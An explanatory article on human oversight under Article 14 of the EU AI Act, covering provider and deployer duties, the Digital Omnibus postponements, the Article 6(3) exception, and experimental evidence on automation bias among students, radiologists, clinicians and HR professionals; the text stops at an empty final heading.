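# Human oversight and automation bias under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

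## What is Article 14 and when does it apply?

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These systems face the Act's strictest product requirements and include software for ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or identifying people from camera images. The companies and public bodies that build them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties in Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

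### A product-safety law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 with a scheme of risk levels, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels in the final version. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring. High-risk systems are one level below the bans, and companies may sell them only after the systems meet a list of requirements. Most of the rules for high-risk systems follow the model of EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act mainly requires transparency from systems at the third level and leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated.

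Those requirements are in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter and cover matters such as human oversight, risk management, data and cybersecurity. Before sale, the provider (the body that develops the system and markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment. *Article 3* defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the Section 2 requirements. The provider then affixes the CE marking to indicate that it does. If the provider follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal), the system is presumed to meet the requirements which that standard covers.

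For some products, an outside organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment. Among the sensitive uses that the Act itself lists, only biometric systems currently fall within the notified bodies' remit, according to the recitals (explanatory preamble) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The provider of a CV-ranking tool therefore judges for itself whether people can oversee the tool effectively, and public authorities can check that judgement only afterwards.

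### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery. In the Digital Omnibus, the legislature narrowed what counts as a safety component. The provider must intend the component to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, so software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not qualify just because it is inside a regulated product.

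The other route depends on the system's intended use. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that sorts CVs for recruitment. A provider who relies on the exception must document the reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

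Classification on this second route depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, contracts and advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended if a company markets a general assistant as suitable for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the sales material contradicts that exclusion. The guidelines are not binding and were still a draft in mid-November 2026.

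Adding a person to the process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class either. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement is irrelevant to classification because it cannot change what a system is for, but it is required for compliance once the system is classified as high-risk. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) is more cautious. It gives most weight to the system's actual influence on employment decisions, and says that a human who formally makes the final decision "will not necessarily" keep the system out of the high-risk class. On either reading, an employer that has a recruiter approve every ranking can still have a high-risk system, and whether it complies then depends partly on the quality of the recruiter's review.

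### Provider, deployer and overseer

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a private hospital buys it to fill nursing posts. The firm is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The overseer is the recruiter whom the hospital assigns to monitor the tool. The Act has no short name for this role and refers only to the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. The article on deployers' duties requires those persons to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

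The hospital would be both provider and deployer if it built the tool itself and used it under its own name. It would also take on a provider's obligations if it put its own trademark on the firm's tool, substantially modified that tool, or turned a general-purpose chatbot into a CV-ranking system. Repurposing a chatbot this way takes no programming skill, so a personnel office could become a provider without realizing it.

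Article 14 places duties mainly on the firm and Article 26 on the hospital. Neither places a duty on the recruiter. The law regulates her conduct only indirectly, through requirements on what the firm builds for her and how the hospital chooses, trains and supports her.

### What Article 14 contains

The text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page carries in its current form, has five paragraphs. The first sets the general duty of effective oversight by design. The second gives its aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the third divides the practical measures between those the provider builds in and those it specifies for the deployer to carry out. The fourth lists five capacities that the overseer must have, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

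- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it;
- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- to intervene or bring the system safely to a halt.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing a face or other trait with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt.

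Only the second of the five capacities concerns the overseer's own habits of mind. Article 14 describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, and singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. The CV-ranking tool is such a system. If the tool ranks well, a recruiter who follows it will usually be right. Relying on it becomes a problem when she gives an output more weight than it deserves, which can lead to two kinds of mistake.

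A commission error is following a wrong output. Suppose the tool misreads a foreign nursing diploma and ranks an experienced nurse near the bottom of the list. The recruiter could catch the mistake by checking the CV on her screen, but she rejects the nurse because of the rank. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Suppose the tool also marks applicants whose professional registration has lapsed, but fails to mark one. The recruiter would have noticed the expiry date if she had read the file, but without a warning she does not read it and passes the applicant on.

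The power to override helps somewhat against commission errors, because the recruiter can question the output on the screen. With an omission error she has nothing to override, so she has to look for a problem that the system has given her no reason to suspect.

### When the duties apply

The Act applies in stages. Eight of its nine bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, added the ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. That ban applies from 2 December 2026. The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Omnibus moved both dates.

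| | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | recruitment, credit scoring, biometrics | medical devices, toys, lifts |
| Original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Date now | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement is sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second. The amending law took effect only six days before the Annex III duties would have started. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the EU institutions had separated it from a larger package of digital legislation and fast-tracked it to meet that deadline.

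In the recitals, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The harmonised standards and the other specifications and guidance on how to comply were late. The European Parliament notes that the European standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines. Member states were also late in setting up the national authorities that supervise the rules. The legislature reasoned that applying the duties on the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than keeping that date could justify.

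The first reason matters for Article 14 because "effectively overseen" is an open phrase, and without a standard the firm in the example would have to decide alone what it demands of a ranking screen. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to its confirmation that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the Parliament rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standards are delayed again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and warns companies not to plan on a further extension.

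The delay did not change the wording of Article 14. The Commission's online edition, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 14 has no such label. The legislature did soften the separate duty on AI literacy, meaning staff knowledge about AI. It also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for AI in machines to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may now limit particular AI Act requirements where the product's own legislation already gives equivalent protection.

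### Systems already on the market

Under a transitional rule in Article 111, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant new date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The rule applies to a type and model rather than to each unit. Cuatrecasas explains that if the provider lawfully placed one unit on the market before that date, further units of the same type and model carry no additional obligations as long as the design stays the same.

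If the software firm first sells its CV-ranking tool in March 2027, it may keep selling that version in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The rule covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the hospital would not have to assign a trained overseer under Article 26 either. The rule's effect will depend largely on what counts as a significant change, because vendors update this kind of software often. The rule also gives companies with a nearly finished product a reason to launch before December 2027 and leave the design unchanged afterwards, which would keep the oldest interfaces in use the longest.

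Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030, so they have no open-ended exemption. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that certain components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems have until 31 December 2030.

None of these duties applies yet, so Article 14 has no enforcement record. Evidence on whether its measures work has to come from experiments and from cases under other rules.

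### Presence and examination

Some organisations are already preparing, but IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, describes compliance teams that answer the demand for human oversight by pointing to an organisational chart. A chart can show that somebody holds the post. With more paperwork, the hospital could also show that its recruiter attended a course and has the authority to overrule the tool.

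Two recruiters with the same training and authority may review a tool's rankings differently. One opens the files of low-ranked applicants and compares them with the tool's reasons. The other scrolls down the list and clicks "approve". When the ranking is sound, both produce the same result and leave the same approval in the records. The second recruiter has given a formal sign-off, meaning a human approval without any examination that could have changed the outcome. The firm's conformity assessment cannot show which kind of review took place, because the firm completed it before either recruiter used the tool. It can show that the tool displays its reasons and that the override button works. A law can require an organisation to assign someone who is able to object, but this does not ensure that the person examines anything before approving.

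## What must providers and deployers do under Article 14?

A regulator would have to rely mainly on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) to show that a tool that invites formal sign-offs breaches the article. The Act does not define the word, and the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 concerns quality management, according to the European Parliament. The rest of Article 14 gives some guidance on what oversight is for, which measures count and what an overseer must be able to do.

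### The first three paragraphs

The design duty in Article 14(1) includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the provider of a CV-ranking tool is also responsible for the screen the recruiter uses. The duty covers the whole period of use, so testing the tool thoroughly before sale and auditing its results once a year are not enough if nobody can follow its work in between.

Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements in the same section of the Act. The firm that sells the CV-ranking tool therefore has to work on how the tool reads foreign nursing diplomas, and cannot leave it to a recruiter to catch the mistakes. As a result, the mistakes that reach the recruiter are often ones that the firm's own tests missed, and she has less data and time to find them than the firm had.

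Article 14(2) also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the purpose the provider has set. Suppose the firm sells its tool as an aid to reading applications, and a hiring manager rejects everyone below rank fifty without opening a file. That is arguably misuse that any vendor could predict. If so, the firm must design against over-reliance under Article 14(2) as well as under the later paragraph that mentions automation bias.

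Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Oversight that is adequate for a tool that reorders a list of twenty applicants would not be enough if the tool emailed rejections to thousands of people by itself. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Building a prompt that appears when a recruiter rejects an unread application takes far more work than adding a sentence to the manual telling recruiters to read every file, but Article 14(3) does not expressly rank built-in measures above written ones. The provider's choice is still limited, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and an instruction that recruiters predictably ignore does little to help them do so.

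### What the overseer must be able to do

One of the five capacities in Article 14(4) is understanding and monitoring the system. For the recruiter using the CV-ranking tool, this means knowing where the tool is weak and being able to notice when it performs unexpectedly. She can learn about the weaknesses from a manual, but noticing a problem usually takes data on many cases, because a single ranking rarely looks odd on its own.

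The legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A provider states that its tool selects every group at a rate at least 80% of that of the most-selected group. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. An overseer could easily miss this unless the system displayed selection rates by group. Even a deployer who sees the figure may judge the process fair, because with groups this small, one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead.

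The second capacity is to remain aware of automation bias, and lawyers disagree about whether a written warning is enough. The third is to interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees a score of 72 has to know whether it is a probability, a percentile or a sum of points. The text mentions the interpretation tools "available" only as an example of what to take into account, so it does not require an explanation for every output.

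The overseer must also be able, "in any particular situation", to leave the system unused or to disregard, override or reverse its output. "Reverse" implies that some outputs will already have taken effect, so the recruiter needs a way to reinstate a rejected applicant. Finally, she must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or a similar procedure. For a ranking tool, a safe state could mean that all applications stay accessible in order of arrival.

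The phrase "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five capacities. The provider must do more than inform the person assigned to oversight. It must deliver a system that lets her exercise these capacities, and an override option hidden four menus deep would do little to enable her. The word "enabled" also limits the provider's responsibility, because the provider does not have to ensure that the recruiter uses the option or uses it well.

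The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" lets the provider scale each capacity to the product. For example, an emergency stop matters more for a surgical robot than for a ranked list. The phrase also lets a provider argue that a costly function, such as statistics by group, is out of proportion to the risk. The provider of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own conformity, so it is the first to judge that argument. But Article 14(1) does not contain the phrase, so a provider that scales the capacities down must still deliver a system that people can effectively oversee.

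### Approving each decision or monitoring the system

Suppose the hospital wants to reject the lower half of the ranked list. It could require the recruiter to approve every rejection before it goes out, which is often called "human in the loop". Or it could let the tool send the rejections while she watches a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong, which is often called "human on the loop".

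Article 14(1) to (4) requires a person who can monitor and intervene, but does not require anyone to approve each decision. The only rule in the article that requires confirmation before the deployer acts is Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification. The legislature introduced that rule with the words "in addition", which would make little sense if the general duty already included prior approval. Proportionality can still favour approval in a particular case. For example, automatic rejection involves more autonomy than reordering a list and is harder to undo, so a provider might struggle to justify monitoring alone.

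Requiring approval identifies a person responsible for each decision, but it does not guarantee that she examines it carefully. If 400 people apply and the hospital gives the recruiter one eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds per application. If she monitors the system instead, she can study overall patterns and look closely at a few files, but a mistaken rejection may reach the applicant before anyone has reviewed it.

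Data protection law may require more than Article 14 does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The EU's Court of Justice applied it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the ruling means that Article 22 applies if the final decision on the loan rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that companies can comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. The hospital could have its recruiter approve every rejection and still need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the applicant's consent.

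### How the provider's instructions bind the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. In the version adopted in 2024, these must describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. They must also state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. Article 26(1), in the European Commission's online edition, requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to those instructions. The deployer is therefore legally required to follow much of what the provider writes about oversight.

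The hospital must also meet Article 26(2)'s requirements for choosing and supporting an overseer, which are stricter than the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus, that general duty has required companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee any specific level of it, according to Legal 500. If the recruiter is junior to the manager who wants the post filled by Friday, she may have an override button but lack the authority to use it.

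Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the measures the provider has indicated. The hospital can decide who reviews applications and when, but it cannot drop a measure. The position is less clear if the manual sets a recommended maximum of sixty applications a day for each recruiter. The vendor would call this an oversight measure, and the hospital could reply that staffing is its own business. Few vendors are likely to include such a limit, because customers comparing products would see it as a drawback.

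Article 27, as adopted in 2024, also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe in writing how they will implement human oversight according to the instructions. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The private hospital probably has this duty, because the recitals give healthcare as an example of a public service. A supermarket chain that used the same tool to hire cashiers would not, though it might still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, for which Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's Article 13 information.

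### The CV-ranking tool from both sides

The Act does not prescribe specific features for a CV-ranking tool. The table shows one reasonable way for the firm and the hospital to provide each capacity.

| Capacity | What the software firm builds or writes down | What the hospital arranges |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A list of known weaknesses, such as foreign diplomas; a display of selection rates over time | Training on those weaknesses; a person who checks the rates regularly |
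| Remain aware of automation bias | An explanation of the tendency; reminders on the ranking screen | Training that covers the tendency; enough time to read files |
| Interpret the output | The meaning of the score; the main reasons for each rank, next to the CV | Practice on real nursing applications |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A control that changes a rank or restores a rejected applicant | Authority to overrule the ranking without the hiring manager's consent |
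| Stop | A switch that turns off the ranking and keeps every application accessible | A manual procedure and the staff to run it |

The hospital has further duties under Article 26, whatever features the firm chooses. It must keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months. It must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk within the meaning of the Act, it must suspend use and inform the firm and the supervisory authority. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If its own nurses apply for posts through the tool, it probably has to inform them and their representatives beforehand.

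The firm can complete most of the duties in its column before the first sale, but most of those in the hospital's column require staff time for as long as the tool is in use.

### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act divides these responsibilities unevenly. In the psychological research they review, automation bias depends partly on the interface and how it presents information, but also on tiredness, training, workload, task complexity, accountability for the outcome and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and much of the working environment, and the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Yet Article 14(4)(b), which mentions automation bias, addresses the provider, and Article 26 does not mention it.

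They trace this to European product-safety law, which focuses on manufacturers. Lawmakers discussed moving a significant part of the responsibility for oversight to deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect those discussions.

The division can also encourage providers worried about liability for over-reliance to design screens that cast doubt on every output. Overseers might then reject good recommendations. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and could also harm the people affected, for example when a recruiter passes over a nurse whom the tool had ranked correctly.

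### A wider reading of Article 26

Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence, training and support but does not specify what they are necessary for. Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by reading the provision in light of Article 14. They argue that because the legislature considered automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, deployers must also enable awareness of it as far as they control its causes. They describe this reading as possible and plausible.

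The Act's text supports them well on training. Article 26(3) refers to the oversight measures indicated by the provider, and under Article 14(3) deployers are to carry out some of those measures, so it is natural to read the two articles together. A recruiter whose course never mentioned automation bias would lack training for one of the five capacities she should have under Article 14.

Their case is weaker for workload and incentives. Competence, training and authority are attributes of the overseer, so only "support" could plausibly cover the time she has for each file. A hospital would answer that Article 26(3) protects its freedom to organise its resources. A court might also infer that the legislature deliberately left automation bias out of Article 26, since it had named it in Article 14.

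Even if a court accepted the reading in full, the hospital would only have a duty to enable awareness. Cutting the recruiter's load from 400 applications a day to 100 might reduce her reliance on the ranking without making her any more aware of that reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that workload measures can work this way. The provider could instead put a workload limit in the instructions for use, if it was willing to. Article 26(1) would then give the limit some legal force, subject to the dispute over Article 26(3).

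### The exception for systems that assist a human

None of these duties applies if the provider can use the exception in Article 6(3) for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review";
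- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider itself assesses whether the exception applies. If it relies on the exception, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the obligations in the high-risk chapter, as the European Commission confirms in its draft classification guidelines of May 2026.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias undermines the reasoning behind the exception. A person may rely too much on a system that its provider intended only to support her decision, and it is hard to prove afterwards that the system did not influence her. The exception's conditions set no standards for the role of the person who decides, and the awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b) applies only to systems that remain high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address Article 14(4)(b) explicitly before they use the exception.

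The Commission's draft guidelines answer part of this objection. They treat the type and degree of human involvement only as evidence that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task, or only improves completed work. The Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks its input data is unlikely to perform a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends a specific outcome in a case does more than prepare an assessment. But software that points a benefits official to the relevant legal provisions could qualify as preparatory.

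The CV-ranking tool cannot use the exception in any case, because the exception never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as a person's performance at work. The draft also includes a job-matching system that closely resembles the hospital's tool. Users can review and override its rankings, but the Commission classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are still a primary input to the decision. The Commission makes a similar point about software for background checks on applicants, where human review is "formally part of the process" but the output heavily influences who advances. In both examples, the Commission judges the system by how people are likely to use its output, and a nominal reviewer does not change the classification.

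The objection holds up better for systems that detect deviations. One of the Commission's examples is a system that compares officials' completed eligibility checks with past decisions. The official has at least reached her own view before the system flags anything. But a flag could persuade her to change a correct decision, and she may never recheck a wrong decision that the system did not flag.

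The Commission's safeguard is a demanding definition of "proper" review. The review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer must consider the elements of the original assessment together with the system's result. The system must flag each discrepancy and give information about it. However, the condition concerns what the provider intends. Once the system is outside the high-risk class, Article 26 does not oblige the public agency to give the reviewer training, authority or support, even though the exception relies on good human review. Supervisory authorities can later find that a provider misclassified its system, but usually only after people have begun to use it.

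The consultation on the draft was due to run until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Legal 500 reported that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The draft covers only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, and could use them to explain what "effectively" means in Article 14.

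## How strong is automation bias in people who check AI outputs?

Anyone writing guidance on what "effectively" means has to assume something about how many wrong outputs a person will catch. In experiments with students, radiologists and orthopaedic clinicians, people gave a wrong answer after roughly a third to four-fifths of the wrong outputs they saw. Many of them were still more accurate with the system than without it. Other researchers have found that some people give an algorithm no more weight than a human adviser, or reject its good advice once they have seen it fail.

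### Why people stop checking

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, psychologists treat automation bias mainly as a matter of where people direct attention. If the hospital's CV-ranking tool has made no visible mistake for weeks, the recruiter learns that opening a file almost never changes her decision, so she turns her attention to the phone calls and vacancies that do need it.

Checking also takes effort, and the same effort catches fewer errors as the tool improves. Suppose a hospital reviewer needs five minutes to read an applicant's file and always spots an error when she does. If the tool is wrong about one applicant in ten, she finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, she finds one every eight hours and twenty minutes, more than a full working day. Her manager will notice the delay, but probably nobody will notice that the hospital wrongly rejected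 a nurse.

Even people who keep checking miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

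A more accurate system can therefore be harder to oversee. If the recruiter missed errors at the rates in the baggage task, she would catch about 34 errors and miss six with a tool that got 40 of 400 applicants wrong. With a better tool that got only four wrong, she would catch about three and miss one. Applicants as a group are better off with the better tool, but the recruiter is less likely to notice each error it makes. A hospital whose tool improved as much would pay the same overseer for the same hours of reading and get less than a tenth as many corrections.

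The arithmetic is only an illustration, because reading CVs differs from searching images, but evidence from breast screening is consistent with it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of examinations in which cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. They detected a markedly higher share of the cancers than radiologists had in the original screening of the same women, and raised more false alarms. The rarity of cancer in ordinary screening is a plausible reason for part of that gap, although the working conditions also differed.

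In the same study, the radiologists' mean time for double-reading an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds when they had AI support. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they flagged, fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy women they left unflagged, rose by 28%. Faster reading with more missed cancers looks like automation bias, but the large drop in false alarms suggests that the radiologists also became more reluctant to flag anything. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, depending on how it weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

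### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the later research builds on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The detailed figures are in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

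On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert, so students could make an omission error by missing the event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six recommendations, a commission error rate of 65%, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

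These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was correct 94% of the time. They still followed it when reliable instruments on the same screen disagreed. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation cannot establish whether the feeling or the errors came first.

Students who had the aid looked at the gauges less effectively, yet they were not measurably better at keeping the symbol on the target and did not find the experiment easier. This fits poorly with the idea that the aid freed their attention for other work.

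The 1999 abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this holds for the events on which the aid failed. Across all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would have bought the aid, and its staff would have started making a kind of error they had hardly made before.

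### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Students taking part for course credit may not behave like professionals with years of training in the task. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Before deciding, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

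Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group made errors on more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced group had 11 radiologists, who averaged five months' practice reading mammograms, so its result applies mainly to people new to the job.

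The drops of 37 to 60 percentage points overstate the effect of the wrong suggestions alone, because the comparison is with readings where a right suggestion helped the radiologists. Radiologists reading without any suggestion might have scored somewhere in between. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) considers the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the readers were reacting to a simulated product.

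Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once without AI markings and once with them, and some markings were false alarms. Of the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the markings and only 23.3% with them. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

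### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

An organisation can't use either breast-imaging experiment to estimate how often AI would lead its own staff to change a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers in Beijing measured such changes directly, using a real AI system that detects ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed the same 200 MRI scans once with the AI and once without, in randomised order and at least 14 days apart. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the AI or held a patent on it.

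Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, higher than the AI's own accuracy of about 91%. In the 8,000 assisted readings, the AI corrected a clinician 833 times and misled one 132 times. The researchers counted a clinician as misled only if the same person had diagnosed that scan correctly without the AI. The 132 cases made up 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians still made with the AI.

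| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Times corrected, per person | Times misled, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts (9) | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Sports medicine trainees (16) | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians (15) | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

The AI misled the least specialised group almost three times as often as it misled the experts, but it also corrected that group's mistakes eight times as often. A hospital that chose who uses the AI so as to minimise automation bias would give it to the experts, who benefit least from it.

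The published breakdown also allows a fairer test of deference. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the AI misled the clinician about a quarter of the time. When the AI was right and the clinician had been wrong alone, the clinician adopted the correct diagnosis about 97% of the time. Clinicians were therefore considerably able to distinguish good advice from bad. They were misled most often where the AI's confidence was lowest, in a range where it was only 25%, even though the screen showed that confidence. In part of that range, they were less accurate than without any AI.

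Estimates of automation bias depend on how it is measured. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts every answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias. This can exaggerate the effect, because some trainees would have made the same mistake without any suggestion. By a similar count, clinicians in the knee experiment gave a wrong diagnosis after about a third of the AI's errors, but many of those mistakes would have happened anyway.

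### Hiring and lending

A later operation or biopsy can often confirm whether a medical image was read correctly. Annex III includes decisions whose worst errors may be visible only across many cases. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, studied about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair.

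The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice was discriminatory. Their choices were less gender-biased with the fair system, but their own biases still affected the results. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

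People would accept fair and unfair advice equally often if they had automation bias, but also if they could not see the unfairness or did not think it was their job to correct it. Paying more attention to each file would probably help little with errors that show up only in selection rates.

Attention seems to matter for errors in a single application. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people verified the tool's output.

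### Language models

Most of these experiments used systems that produce a score, a category or a mark on an image. A large language model can also write a paragraph giving reasons for its output. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six patient cases. Mean diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained planted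 errors, so scores on those cases presumably fell by more than the difference between the means. All the physicians had completed a course on AI, so the trial is also relevant to how much training helps.

The trial shows that physicians can defer to an AI system even when using it is voluntary. It does not isolate the effect of fluent prose, because no group received the same wrong diagnosis as a bare label. The result may also soon be out of date, because newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks. This reduces the total harm, but it could leave physicians less prepared for the remaining mistakes, since people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

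### Evidence against general deference

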